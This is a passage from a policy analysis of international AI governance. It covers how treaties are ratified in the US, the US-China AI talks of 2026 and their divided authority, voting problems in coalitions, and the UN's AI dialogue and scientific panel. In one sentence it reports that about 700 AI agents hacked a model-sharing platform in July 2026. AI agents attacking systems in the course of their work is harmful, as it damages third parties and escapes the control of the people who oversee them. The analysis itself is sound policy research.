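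Political commitments are even easier to abandon. The Obama administration treated the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as a political commitment, and the United States withdrew in 2018. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that Iran kept complying at first, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified.

For AI, the domestic law that binds companies may matter more than the form of the international agreement. If a treaty required 50 days of testing but its terms did not apply directly in American courts, Congress would have to pass a law before the government could enforce the rule against developers. An executive agreement could impose the rule only if the president already had the power to do so. An act of Congress could both approve the agreement and require the testing, and a president who later left the agreement could not repeal the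 requirement.

Approval in Washington is also not enough to bring a treaty into force, because that depends on the other parties too. The Senate approved START II, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by 87 votes to 4 in 1996, but it never entered into force.

### The Congress of January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will chair the committees that hold hearings on AI and decide which bills and treaties come to a vote. A committee chair can also delay a vote. In 2010 the Democratic chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee postponed the vote on New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, by several months after opposition emerged.

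The new majorities make an AI testing law more likely to reach President Trump. He could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 votes to end debate. A treaty would need 67 votes if every senator voted, so it would still depend on Republican votes.

Congress cannot make a president negotiate, sign an agreement or submit one for approval. It can refuse funding, attach conditions to spending, and pass a resolution like Byrd-Hagel to tell foreign governments what the Senate would reject. Trump could still make executive agreements and political commitments without a vote, although under the 2023 reporting rules Congress should learn of the significant ones.

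### Do hawks get approval more cheaply?

Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, visited China in 1972, and people have said since then that only a hawk can make peace with an enemy. Kreps and colleagues think doves can do it too, but that they have to give up more to get an agreement ratified, a difference they call the ratification premium.

The model has three main actors: a president, the senator whose vote decides ratification, and an "endorser" (a senator who specialises in defence). The president and the endorser know whether the foreign government will keep its side of an arms treaty, but the deciding senator does not.

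A hawkish president would cut weapons only if it were safe, so the decision to sign reassures senators. A strongly dovish president might want the cuts even if the other side were going to cheat, so senators learn little from the signature and look for a colleague's endorsement instead. Endorsers tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, and they can ask for concessions in return, usually more military spending in areas that the treaty does not cover. The endorsement is still informative after the president makes these concessions, because an endorser would demand more to support an unsafe treaty and the other senators can see how much the president conceded.

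Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties. In 1972, a Democratic Senate approved Nixon's SALT I agreements by 88 votes to 2. Nixon promised money for a new submarine and a new bomber, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said they were "determined to do anyway" what they had promised. For SALT II, Carter needed the support of Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat. Carter had planned to raise defence spending by 3% a year after inflation, but Nunn wanted 4% to 5%. Carter agreed to about 4% in December 1979, and ratification still seemed possible until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month.

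In the second pair, the Senate approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia with no votes against. Barack Obama's New START was similar in many ways, but Obama promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons when he submitted it, and later raised this to $85 billion over ten years. Jon Kyl, the Republican he had hoped to win over, withdrew his support anyway. Obama found another endorser, and the treaty passed by 71 votes to 26.

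These cases show that Democratic presidents conceded more to win Senate approval, but they don't show that dovishness was the reason. Republican senators also had a partisan motive to deny Obama a success, and the model treats partisanship and hawkishness as interchangeable. Circumstances had also changed, since Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and New START had a new inspection system for senators to criticise, whereas Bush's treaty relied on an existing one. Presidents from the two parties had similar rates of success across all the major arms treaties since 1945.

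Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. Voters know less than their leaders about foreign threats, so they value a hawk's reassurance. An autocrat does not need to reassure voters, and the officials who can remove an autocrat are often well informed. Doves can therefore do better in autocracies, as Gorbachev did in ending the Cold War and Anwar Sadat did in making peace between Egypt and Israel. Their counterparts, Reagan and Menachem Begin, were elected hawks. Neither case includes an autocratic hawk or an elected dove for comparison, so this evidence fits the theory but is only a weak test of it.

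Trump will face a Democratic Senate, as Nixon did. If senators believed he would restrict American AI only when necessary, he might win approval for an AI treaty more easily than a Democrat could. But the parties have no record on AI treaties like the one they have on nuclear arms, so it is unclear whom senators would consider a hawk.

The premium could also undo part of an agreement's benefit. A president who agreed to cap the computing power used in training might have to win votes by funding military AI that the cap did not cover. Kreps and colleagues find the same pattern in arms control, where increases in other weapons partly offset a treaty's cuts.

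### Strict approval and believable promises

The main objection to strict approval rules is that they block good agreements along with bad ones. In the ratification model, senators who cannot tell whether a dovish president's treaty is safe must sometimes reject it, including some treaties that are safe, because a president who was sure of approval would propose unsafe ones too. Strict rules also cause delay. A 1974 treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests did not get Senate approval until 1990, when the vote was 98 to 0. And presidents who expect to lose a Senate vote have a reason to choose an executive agreement instead, which the next president can leave more easily.

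A promise is more credible after it has passed a strict approval vote. Suppose a foreign government gains 20 if both sides carry out a deal, and loses 30 if it acts and its partner does not. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the partner will deliver, its expected result is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 = −5, so it refuses. Now suppose the partner's legislature must vote first and approves only half of all deals, but the partner then delivers on 90% of those. The foreign government can wait for the vote before acting. An approved deal is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15, so the prospect of a deal is worth 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 before the vote, and the strict rule makes possible an agreement that the government would otherwise have refused.

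If the foreign government had believed from the start that the partner was 90% likely to deliver, the deal would have been worth 15 without a vote, and the rule would have halved its value. Strict approval therefore helps most when governments doubt each other's ability to deliver, and only if the vote changes what happens afterwards. A Senate vote on an AI treaty would be weak evidence that the country would deliver if a later president could withdraw at six months' notice. A law requiring developers to test their models would be stronger evidence.

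Legislatures can also vote before talks begin. Congress did this for tariffs when it set the largest cuts a president could negotiate. If it passed a law accepting any AI agreement with at least 45 days of testing, foreign governments would know in advance that a deal requiring 50 days could take effect, but also that Congress would accept 45.

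## When one government has several decision-makers: the US-China AI talks

Congress has not passed a law that would show China which terms the United States would accept in its AI talks with the Trump administration. Several American departments influence what the US negotiators can promise, and those departments disagree. Many bodies share authority over AI in China, too. The talks involve only two countries, but any wider agreement on frontier AI would need both.

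### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Fudan University traces the US-China AI dialogue to a summit in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva the following May. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after Biden left office.

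The US and China took up AI again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Bessent then declared that the dialogue had been established. The United States had also proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

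Xi came to the White House four days later. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and hold the next exchange by November.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. They will probably meet next at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that Xi plans to attend.

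### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the New York talks, argues that both governments suffer from an "expertise-authority gap". The agencies that know most about evaluating advanced models often have no power to act on what they find, while those with power mostly lack the specialists to judge a model and have not used their power as part of a wider AI policy. The two presidents can therefore agree to talk even if no one below them can turn the talks into a working arrangement.

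In Washington, the main bodies have these strengths and weaknesses:

| Body | What it brings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | A secretary who leads the talks and is close to the president | Staff, and much experience of AI policy |
| CAISI, the testing centre in the Commerce Department | The government's largest group of experts on testing frontier models | Power to require a test or stop a release |
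| National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified knowledge of cyberattacks, and political weight | A natural place in early talks with China, since it is an intelligence agency |
| National Cyber Director | Coordination of cyber defence from inside the White House | Model testers, and a remit beyond cybersecurity |
| State Department | Diplomats and arms control specialists | Control over how companies test and release models |

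CAISI's position is especially weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because of a previous job at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. That order brings expertise and authority somewhat closer together by having national security agencies work with CAISI on classified tests of models' cyber abilities. But developers can refuse to take part, and the tests do not cover most other dangers.

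The National Cyber Director's office had tried to become the lead agency on frontier models. In November, Trump replaced the director amid growing technology outages, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Chinese officials who had prepared to deal with that office would have had to start again.

The gap is narrower for nuclear risks. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting for knowledge that could help spread nuclear weapons. The Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear dangers might be the easiest subjects for early technical exchanges, partly because neither government wants AI to give third parties such help. China's AI safety framework lists the same dangers.

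In Beijing, authority is divided differently:

| Body | What it brings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | China's voice in international AI talks | Technical staff, and the rank to direct other bodies |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessments and registration for generative AI, and a short route to the top leadership | A specialist focus on frontier risks, since much of its work is controlling online information |
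| National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body | Influence over investment and computing infrastructure | Technical specialists in model safety |
| Ministries of state security and public security | Cyber expertise and powers of enforcement | A visible role in talks with foreigners |
| CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association | Links to respected scientists and to institutes that test models | Government authority, and any testing of its own |

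CAISI has no exact Chinese counterpart because CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US government's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. Choosing the academy as a technical partner would be awkward for the Commerce Department, which runs both the list and CAISI.

He Lifeng, the vice-premier who oversees finance, commerce and trade talks with the United States, outranks any ministry's diplomats but does not hold the AI portfolio. Another vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, handles science and technology, while Cai Qi, in effect Xi's chief of staff, sits above the cyberspace regulator. Xi can overrule them all, as Trump can overrule his cabinet. But neither president can personally decide which incidents deserve an alert or how to test a model, and neither has clearly given one office the authority to do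 so.

### Diplomats in 2024, trade negotiators in 2026

The officials who met in Geneva worked on diplomacy and national security. The only concrete understanding on AI from that period concerned nuclear weapons, which such officials know well. Neither side had to test a model or ask a company for anything. This is only one case, and the presidents announced the understanding themselves, but a government can reach this sort of agreement without much AI expertise.

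Bessent leads the current talks because he was already leading the trade negotiations they grew out of. This has advantages. Bessent can reach the president easily. Bessent and He Lifeng also already know each other's limits on other subjects. They could also negotiate AI safety together with other issues, so that a country with little to gain from a safety measure gets something else in return.

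The disadvantage is that AI competes with trade for attention. The Chinese account of the New York meeting, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes consultations on economic and trade issues and includes only one sentence on AI. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also attended. When Greer spoke to He by video in early November, he pressed for farm purchases and supplies of rare earths, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026). If AI and trade are negotiated as a single bargain, either side could give up a safety measure in exchange for a trade concession, such as one on soybeans.

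A treasury secretary also notices different dangers than a diplomat does. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that in May Bessent was working with America's 11 largest banks to fix software flaws that new models might exploit. After the New York talks, he said the two countries might agree on the dangers of uncontrollable AI agents and hackers who work for no government. These are reasonable priorities, but a delegation led by arms controllers would probably have asked more about military systems, and one led by CAISI more about testing.

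Shortly before the September talks, Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A negotiator who believes this has good reason to accept an alert line, but little reason to accept a limit that might slow American developers. Whether Bessent is biased, meaning that he wants different terms from his principal, depends on what Trump wants, and Trump's public statements have varied.

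### Mixed signals from Washington

Two days before the White House summit, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Later that day, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts these public statements with the notification system Bessent had already proposed.

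In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details.

Trump can oppose worldwide rules and still want an alert line with China. But leaving AI exactly where it is conflicts with setting up joint guardrails, and he made those two statements only eight weeks apart. An official could have used the president's own words to justify very different instructions for the next meeting.

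The dispute over computer chips is a clearer case of divided authority. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. In November Bessent complained that Lutnick's department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. On 16 November the Commerce Department did tighten one set of rules, to stop Chinese firms from using advanced chips in data centres outside China. The change took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Yet Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits, and told reporters it was unwise to insult China just before arriving.

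This matters for AI safety because looser chip controls are among the things Xi most wants, and Bessent, the lead negotiator, cannot offer them on his own authority. When asked in May about approvals for one Nvidia chip, he said he knew nothing about them and that the decision belonged to Commerce. Bessent has criticised Commerce in public, but he also needs it for the safety agenda itself, since any serious exchange on testing methods would involve its experts at CAISI.

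A divided government can sometimes use its divisions to resist concessions. Bessent could tell He Lifeng that a colleague would block one, much as American negotiators used to cite the Senate. But the other side has to believe that the obstacle will last, and Chinese officials have seen Trump change course several times. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thinks Chinese officials blame divisions within the administration for the latest curbs. She advises them to negotiate with the friendlier parts of it before the Miami summit. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, says in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* that American agencies have "different practices" and that China is being patient while the United States decides what it wants.

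Chinese negotiators therefore have reasons to wait, or to take their requests straight to Trump. He can settle a dispute quickly, but the result may last only as long as he stays interested in it, and he leaves office in January 2029.

### What the two sides agreed, and what they reported

By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for incidents. By the American account, they had also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions and that there should be some joint guardrails. Their public accounts differ at almost every stage:

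| Event | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing summit, May | A fact sheet on trade, Iran and North Korea, with nothing on AI | An agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI |
| New York talks, 20 September | A proposed notification system, and another meeting in about two months | A statement that the two sides had discussed AI |
| Bessent's speech in New York, 10 November | Exchanges on how to test models before release, and a direct channel for alerts | A dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings |
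| Shenzhen summit, 19 November | Human involvement in military decisions, and joint guardrails | Cooperation on AI safety risks, and human control of AI in general |

In May, the American side left AI out of its account, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which lists beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft. By November, the Americans were giving more detail than the Chinese. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers Bessent's plans for testing and alerts. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency, mentions neither.

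After Shenzhen, Chinese state media reported Xi's call for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). But the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. The Americans may have announced a firmer promise than China thinks it made. Or Xi may have agreed in private, and his officials did not want to publicise it. The Chinese readout also left out chips, although they were one of China's main complaints, so a subject's absence from the readout does not prove that the leaders never discussed it.

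No public statement gives a workable definition of the promise to keep humans in charge of military AI. Human involvement could mean that a commander approves a whole operation or every strike within it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

The incident channel has similar gaps. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. A "serious" incident, or one that could threaten national security, triggers an alert, but officials could reasonably disagree about which incidents qualify. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nothing published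 so far settles whether the United States would have to report a similar attack to China.

Suppose the two governments decide to define a serious incident by the damage it causes. China would accept any threshold from $50 million to $300 million, and the Treasury would accept anything from $10 million to $500 million. The NSA insists on at least $200 million, because each alert reveals something about what the agency can detect. CAISI's experts want no more than $100 million, because they think warnings under a higher threshold would come too late to be useful. If the Treasury alone decides for the US, any threshold China would accept is possible. If the NSA must also agree, the range shrinks to $200–300 million. If CAISI must agree too, no threshold is possible.

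Chinese negotiators might not know which of these situations they faced. If Bessent agreed to a $50 million reporting threshold without the NSA's support, the NSA might not pass on a $150 million incident. China would then see the US break a promise that Bessent had made sincerely.

### Bureaucracy or China's aims?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, and others think the main obstacle is what China wants, not how either government is organised. On this view, China's leaders want to catch up with the United States and will not accept limits that get in the way. They may welcome talks for the prestige or as a chance to ask for chips. Better-organised agencies would only help them pursue the same aims more effectively.

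Some evidence supports this. Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. On 8 September three American agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models through "malicious campaigns", probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. Earlier crisis lines have also disappointed American officials, who could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But that silence fits either explanation, because China's leaders may have chosen not to answer, or nobody available may have had permission to speak for them.

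American divisions also do not seem to be a complete obstacle. CAISI's predecessor signed an agreement on joint testing with Britain's AI Safety Institute in April 2024, and the two institutes later tested models together. If the United States can do this with an ally, distrust must explain part of the difficulty with China. The comparison is imperfect, because the agreement dates from the previous administration and the British institute was an obvious partner.

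Beijing, by contrast, worries that the United States will use safety to hold China back. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, says China considers the American "zero sum" attitude the main problem. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. American officials have given China some grounds for suspicion. In May Bessent said he doubted the talks would be happening if China were ahead, and spoke of building American values into AI practices and then spreading them to the world. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

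Mutual suspicion makes technical work harder, even when a request is sensible. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model without access to it. To officials in Washington, this argument can sound like an attempt to obtain American technology. When American developers let the US government test models in secret, Beijing may see the developers as part of the American military effort.

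The Asia Society calls distrust and competition fundamental, and uses divided authority to explain why little happens even when leaders want progress. Both explanations could be partly right, but they lead to different predictions.

If divided authority is the main obstacle, the talks should speed up when each government gives one office both the experts and the power to decide, even if the chip dispute continues. If they stay stuck, China's aims or mutual distrust would be a better explanation. The subjects on which the talks progress would also help identify the obstacle. Comparing ways to test whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon would do little to weaken China's position in the AI race, while letting foreigners inspect its largest data centres could weaken it a lot. Progress on the first but not the second would suggest that competition matters more than organisation,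 provided China had offices capable of doing both.

It is harder to tell whether China is driven by ambition or by fear of containment, because either would lead it to resist limits and ask for chips. The United States could test this by offering a cap on model capabilities slightly above today's best American models. Such a cap would restrict American developers first and give Chinese ones time to catch up. If China refused, fear of being held back would not explain the refusal well, although China might still doubt that the United States would comply. Beijing's suspicions would look more reasonable if the United States refused to offer the cap.

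So far, the missing details of the incident channel somewhat favour the bureaucratic explanation. The United States proposed the channel but has not announced who would answer on its own side, and China's aims cannot explain that. Washington may have chosen someone and kept the name private, so the first serious incident will be a better test. If an alert arrives late, the sending government's records might show whether officials were looking for someone with authority to send it or whether their leaders had told them to keep quiet, but the other government would probably see only the delay.

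## Reaching and keeping a joint position among many states

A wider agreement on frontier AI would bring in governments that often negotiate as a group. The EU's members share one negotiator on many subjects, and other countries could do the same to gain bargaining power with the United States and China. But a group must first settle on a position for its negotiator to defend, and sometimes the group has no joint position even when each member knows exactly what it wants.

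### When the majority has no favourite

Suppose governments A, B and C plan to send one negotiator to talks on testing, and must decide whether to ask for tests of 30, 60 or 90 days. A ranks 30 first, then 60, then 90. B ranks 60 first, then 90, then 30. C ranks 90 first, then 30, then 60. C's ranking is unusual, but C may think that only a 90-day test finds the worst dangers, and that a 60-day test would delay new models without finding much that a 30-day test would miss.

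When three states must choose between 30, 60 and 90 days, A and C may prefer 30 to 60, A and B may prefer 60 to 90, and B and C may prefer 90 to 30. Whichever number the group picks, two of the three states would prefer another. An instruction to seek what the majority wants would therefore not tell a negotiator which number to seek. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such voting cycles in 1785.

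The group can still force a decision by voting on two options and then putting the winner against the third. The result depends on the order of the votes:

| First vote | Option held back | Result if members vote honestly | Result if they look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 against 60 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| 60 against 90 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| 90 against 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 |

With honest voting, the option held back for the second vote always wins, so a chair who wanted 90 days would put 30 against 60 first. But A might foresee that if 30 won, it would then lose to 90, which A likes least, so A would do better to vote for 60 in the first vote. When all three members look ahead like this, the results change, but whoever sets the order can still pick the winner.

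If every ranking of three options were equally likely, three voters would produce a cycle about 6% of the time, and a very large group just under 9%. Disputes about a single number probably produce cycles less often. If C's second choice were 60, for example, 60 would beat both alternatives. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if every member has a favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it, the middle member's favourite beats every other number.

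Cycles are much harder to avoid when a group has something to divide. Suppose the three governments vote by majority on how to share $90 million for testing centres. If each gets $30 million, A and B can outvote C and take $45 million each. C can then offer B $50 million and keep $40 million, after which A can make B or C a better offer. Whatever the division, some two governments would both get more from a different one and can outvote the third.

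### What unanimity costs

A group can prevent cycles by requiring unanimity, since a single objection then preserves the status quo, but it may agree on very little. Suppose a given text has a 10% chance of falling below each member's floor, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* members accept the text is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 81% for two members, 35% for ten and 6% for 27, the size of the EU. For the 193 members of the United Nations, it is about one in 700 million. If 18 votes out of 27 were enough, the same text would pass more than 99.9% of the time.

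Real groups do better than this because their members' floors are not independent. Governments with similar industries tend to want similar things, and small countries often wait to see what a large ally does. If the 27 members formed three blocs of nine, and each bloc always voted together, the text would survive 73% of the time. Drafters also improve the odds by finding out who objects to a passage and rewriting it.

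Rewriting a proposal does not always produce agreement, however. Adding twenty days of testing may win over a cautious government but lose one that is in a hurry, leaving no testing period that every member accepts. A member that knows its consent is essential may also overstate the minimum it would accept, hoping to win a concession.

Adding a second issue can help states reach a joint position. Suppose a rich country values a 60-day testing rule at 5, and a fund for testing centres in poorer countries at −2, because it would pay for the fund. A poorer country values the rule at −1, because it would get new models later, and the fund at 4. One of the two countries would veto each measure on its own, but together the measures are worth 3 to each country, so both could accept them as a package.

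Package deals work better under unanimity than under majority voting, because with majority voting each added issue gives the losers more ways to form a new majority. Even under unanimity, package deals let a member hold up a testing rule to get a larger fund.

### One mandate or several

A collective principal, such as the EU's member governments in the Council, gives its negotiator a single agreed mandate. Several principals can also instruct the same negotiator separately. If Britain, Canada and Japan each hired the same institute under a separate contract to bargain with developers, the institute would have three mandates, and nobody would have made them compatible.

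These arrangements give negotiators different kinds of freedom. Suppose a collective principal's members want 30, 50 and 70 days, and the negotiator agrees to 40. If overruling the deal takes unanimity, the member that wants 30 can block the two that want more. All three would never agree to overrule any deal between 30 and 70 days, so the negotiator can choose freely within that range, though nobody meant to grant that discretion. If a majority could overrule the deal, the members that want 50 and 70 would replace 40 with 50, and only a 50-day deal would be safe from being overruled.

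Governments that contract with the institute separately can each cancel without the others' consent. If Japan wanted 70 days and the institute agreed to 40, Japan could cancel its contract immediately. But if one government asked for at least 70 days and another for at most 40, the institute would have to disobey one of them. It could blame the other government for whatever it did, and each government might rely on the others to check the institute's account.

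A group can also slide from one arrangement towards the other, as the EU's members did at Dayton when some of them undercut Carl Bildt, their joint representative.

### The EU's single voice in trade

A group that agrees on a mandate must still decide how tightly it should bind the negotiator. The political scientist Sophie Meunier studied this choice in the EU's trade talks with the United States in *What Single Voice?* (2000). Meunier argues that unanimity and a tight mandate strengthen the EU when it is defending an existing policy and weaken it when it wants to change someone else's.

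Suppose a group of three countries requires 60 days of testing, and an outside government wants it to require only 20. One member would accept a cut to 20 days, another to 40 and the third to 55. If a majority decides, the negotiator can go down to 40. If all three must agree, the most reluctant member sets the limit, so the negotiator cannot go below 55 and the outside government must accept that or go without a deal. The unanimity rule gives the group Schelling's advantage of being unable to concede, without the group having to plan it.

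Now suppose the outsider tests for 20 days and the group wants it to test for longer. One member wants 25 days, another 50 and the third 80. The first would rather leave the outsider at 20 than have it test for 50, so under unanimity the group can ask for little more than 25. A tight mandate makes this worse, because the negotiator has to consult all three members before offering anything in return.

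Meunier's cases include the farm talks that led to the Blair House agreement. The European Commission's negotiators had unusual freedom when they reached the original terms. France then got its partners to supervise the Commission more closely and to decide by consensus, and the United States made further concessions only after that. In air transport, by contrast, the EU's members negotiated separately. The United States signed an "open skies" agreement with the Netherlands in 1992 and then with other members one at a time, and none could cite the others' objections as a reason to refuse.

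These are only a few cases, and other explanations fit some of them. By late 1993 the American government's authority from Congress to conclude the Uruguay Round was about to expire, so it might have made concessions to a less united Europe too. A united refusal works only if the other side wants a deal badly enough.

Countries that want stricter AI rules abroad are usually seeking change, so on Meunier's account they should avoid unanimity where they can. The EU was in the stronger position in the Council of Europe talks because it was mostly protecting its own AI Act.

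### Who drafts when nobody is in charge

At a conference of sovereign states, no delegation has the right to write the text for the others, so the chair or a pair of co-facilitators often writes it. Co-facilitators are diplomats appointed to consult governments and produce a draft. In *The Power of the Chair* (2010), the political scientist Jonas Tallberg explains why governments accept this. Delegations hide the least they would accept from one another, so they may miss a deal that all of them would accept. They are more willing to tell a chair in confidence.

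That knowledge also gives a chair some power. If every state would accept any period from 45 to 55 days and only the chair knows this, a chair from a cautious country can propose 55 and present it as the only possible compromise. Appointing two co-chairs with different interests makes this harder.

Small groups can draft faster but may lose the support of the other states. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, a small group of leaders wrote an accord on the last day. Several countries outside the group objected, and the full conference "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it.

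Most such conferences decide by consensus, which usually means that nobody formally objects. A government that dislikes a text can stay silent without voting for it, so consensus is easier to reach than a unanimous vote. The chair also has to judge whether an objection is enough to block a decision. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, Bolivia objected to the final text. Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, who chaired the conference, declared it adopted anyway, on the ground that consensus did not give one country a veto. She could do this because almost every other country wanted the text.

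### The UN's two AI bodies

The United Nations has used both co-facilitators and consensus in negotiations on AI. As co-facilitators, diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain led the consultations on a resolution to create a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. When the Dialogue was launched in September 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised the "spirit of compromise" among governments (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*).

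The compromise considerably weakened one paragraph. Under an earlier United Nations draft (2025), co-facilitators would consult governments on a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which the Assembly would adopt before reviewing the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The final version, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), omits that resolution. Instead, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to seek "common understandings on priority areas" as an input to the review and to further discussions.

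The UN General Assembly adopted this text without a vote in August 2025. Drafters who want no objection from any of 193 governments have good reason to remove anything that might provoke one, but this does not prove why the paragraph changed.

The scientific panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Each year they must write one summary report that is relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The panel could therefore report how many dangerous capabilities a 20-day test tends to miss, but it could not tell governments to require 50 days. Neither body may deal with military AI.

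According to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the panel's members came from more than 2,600 candidates. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel's first report warned that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. When governments disagree about the facts, shared evidence of this kind could bring their floors closer together. It would help less when they agree on the danger but disagree about who should pay to reduce it.

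The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a "non-negotiating format" in which governments, companies and scientists exchange views, so no delegation had to say how many days of testing it would accept. The Dialogue ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of global governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

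The meeting did widen participation. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports that 111 of the countries present had never before taken part in discussions on AI governance. The consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, also suggested a possible package. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and computers to use or test AI. Most other groups put safety first.

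Governments that care most about capacity might accept safety rules in exchange for help building it. High-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to figures from a UN official in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Guterres has proposed a fund that would help countries test AI systems in local conditions. But rich countries would have to pay for most of it, and the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget.

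### Does anyone have a mandate for a global framework?

On 23 November 2026, Guterres opened a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. According to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, he urged governments to develop a multilateral framework "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight. The framework would include common safety measures, coordinated testing, a minimum level of transparency and outside evaluation of frontier models.

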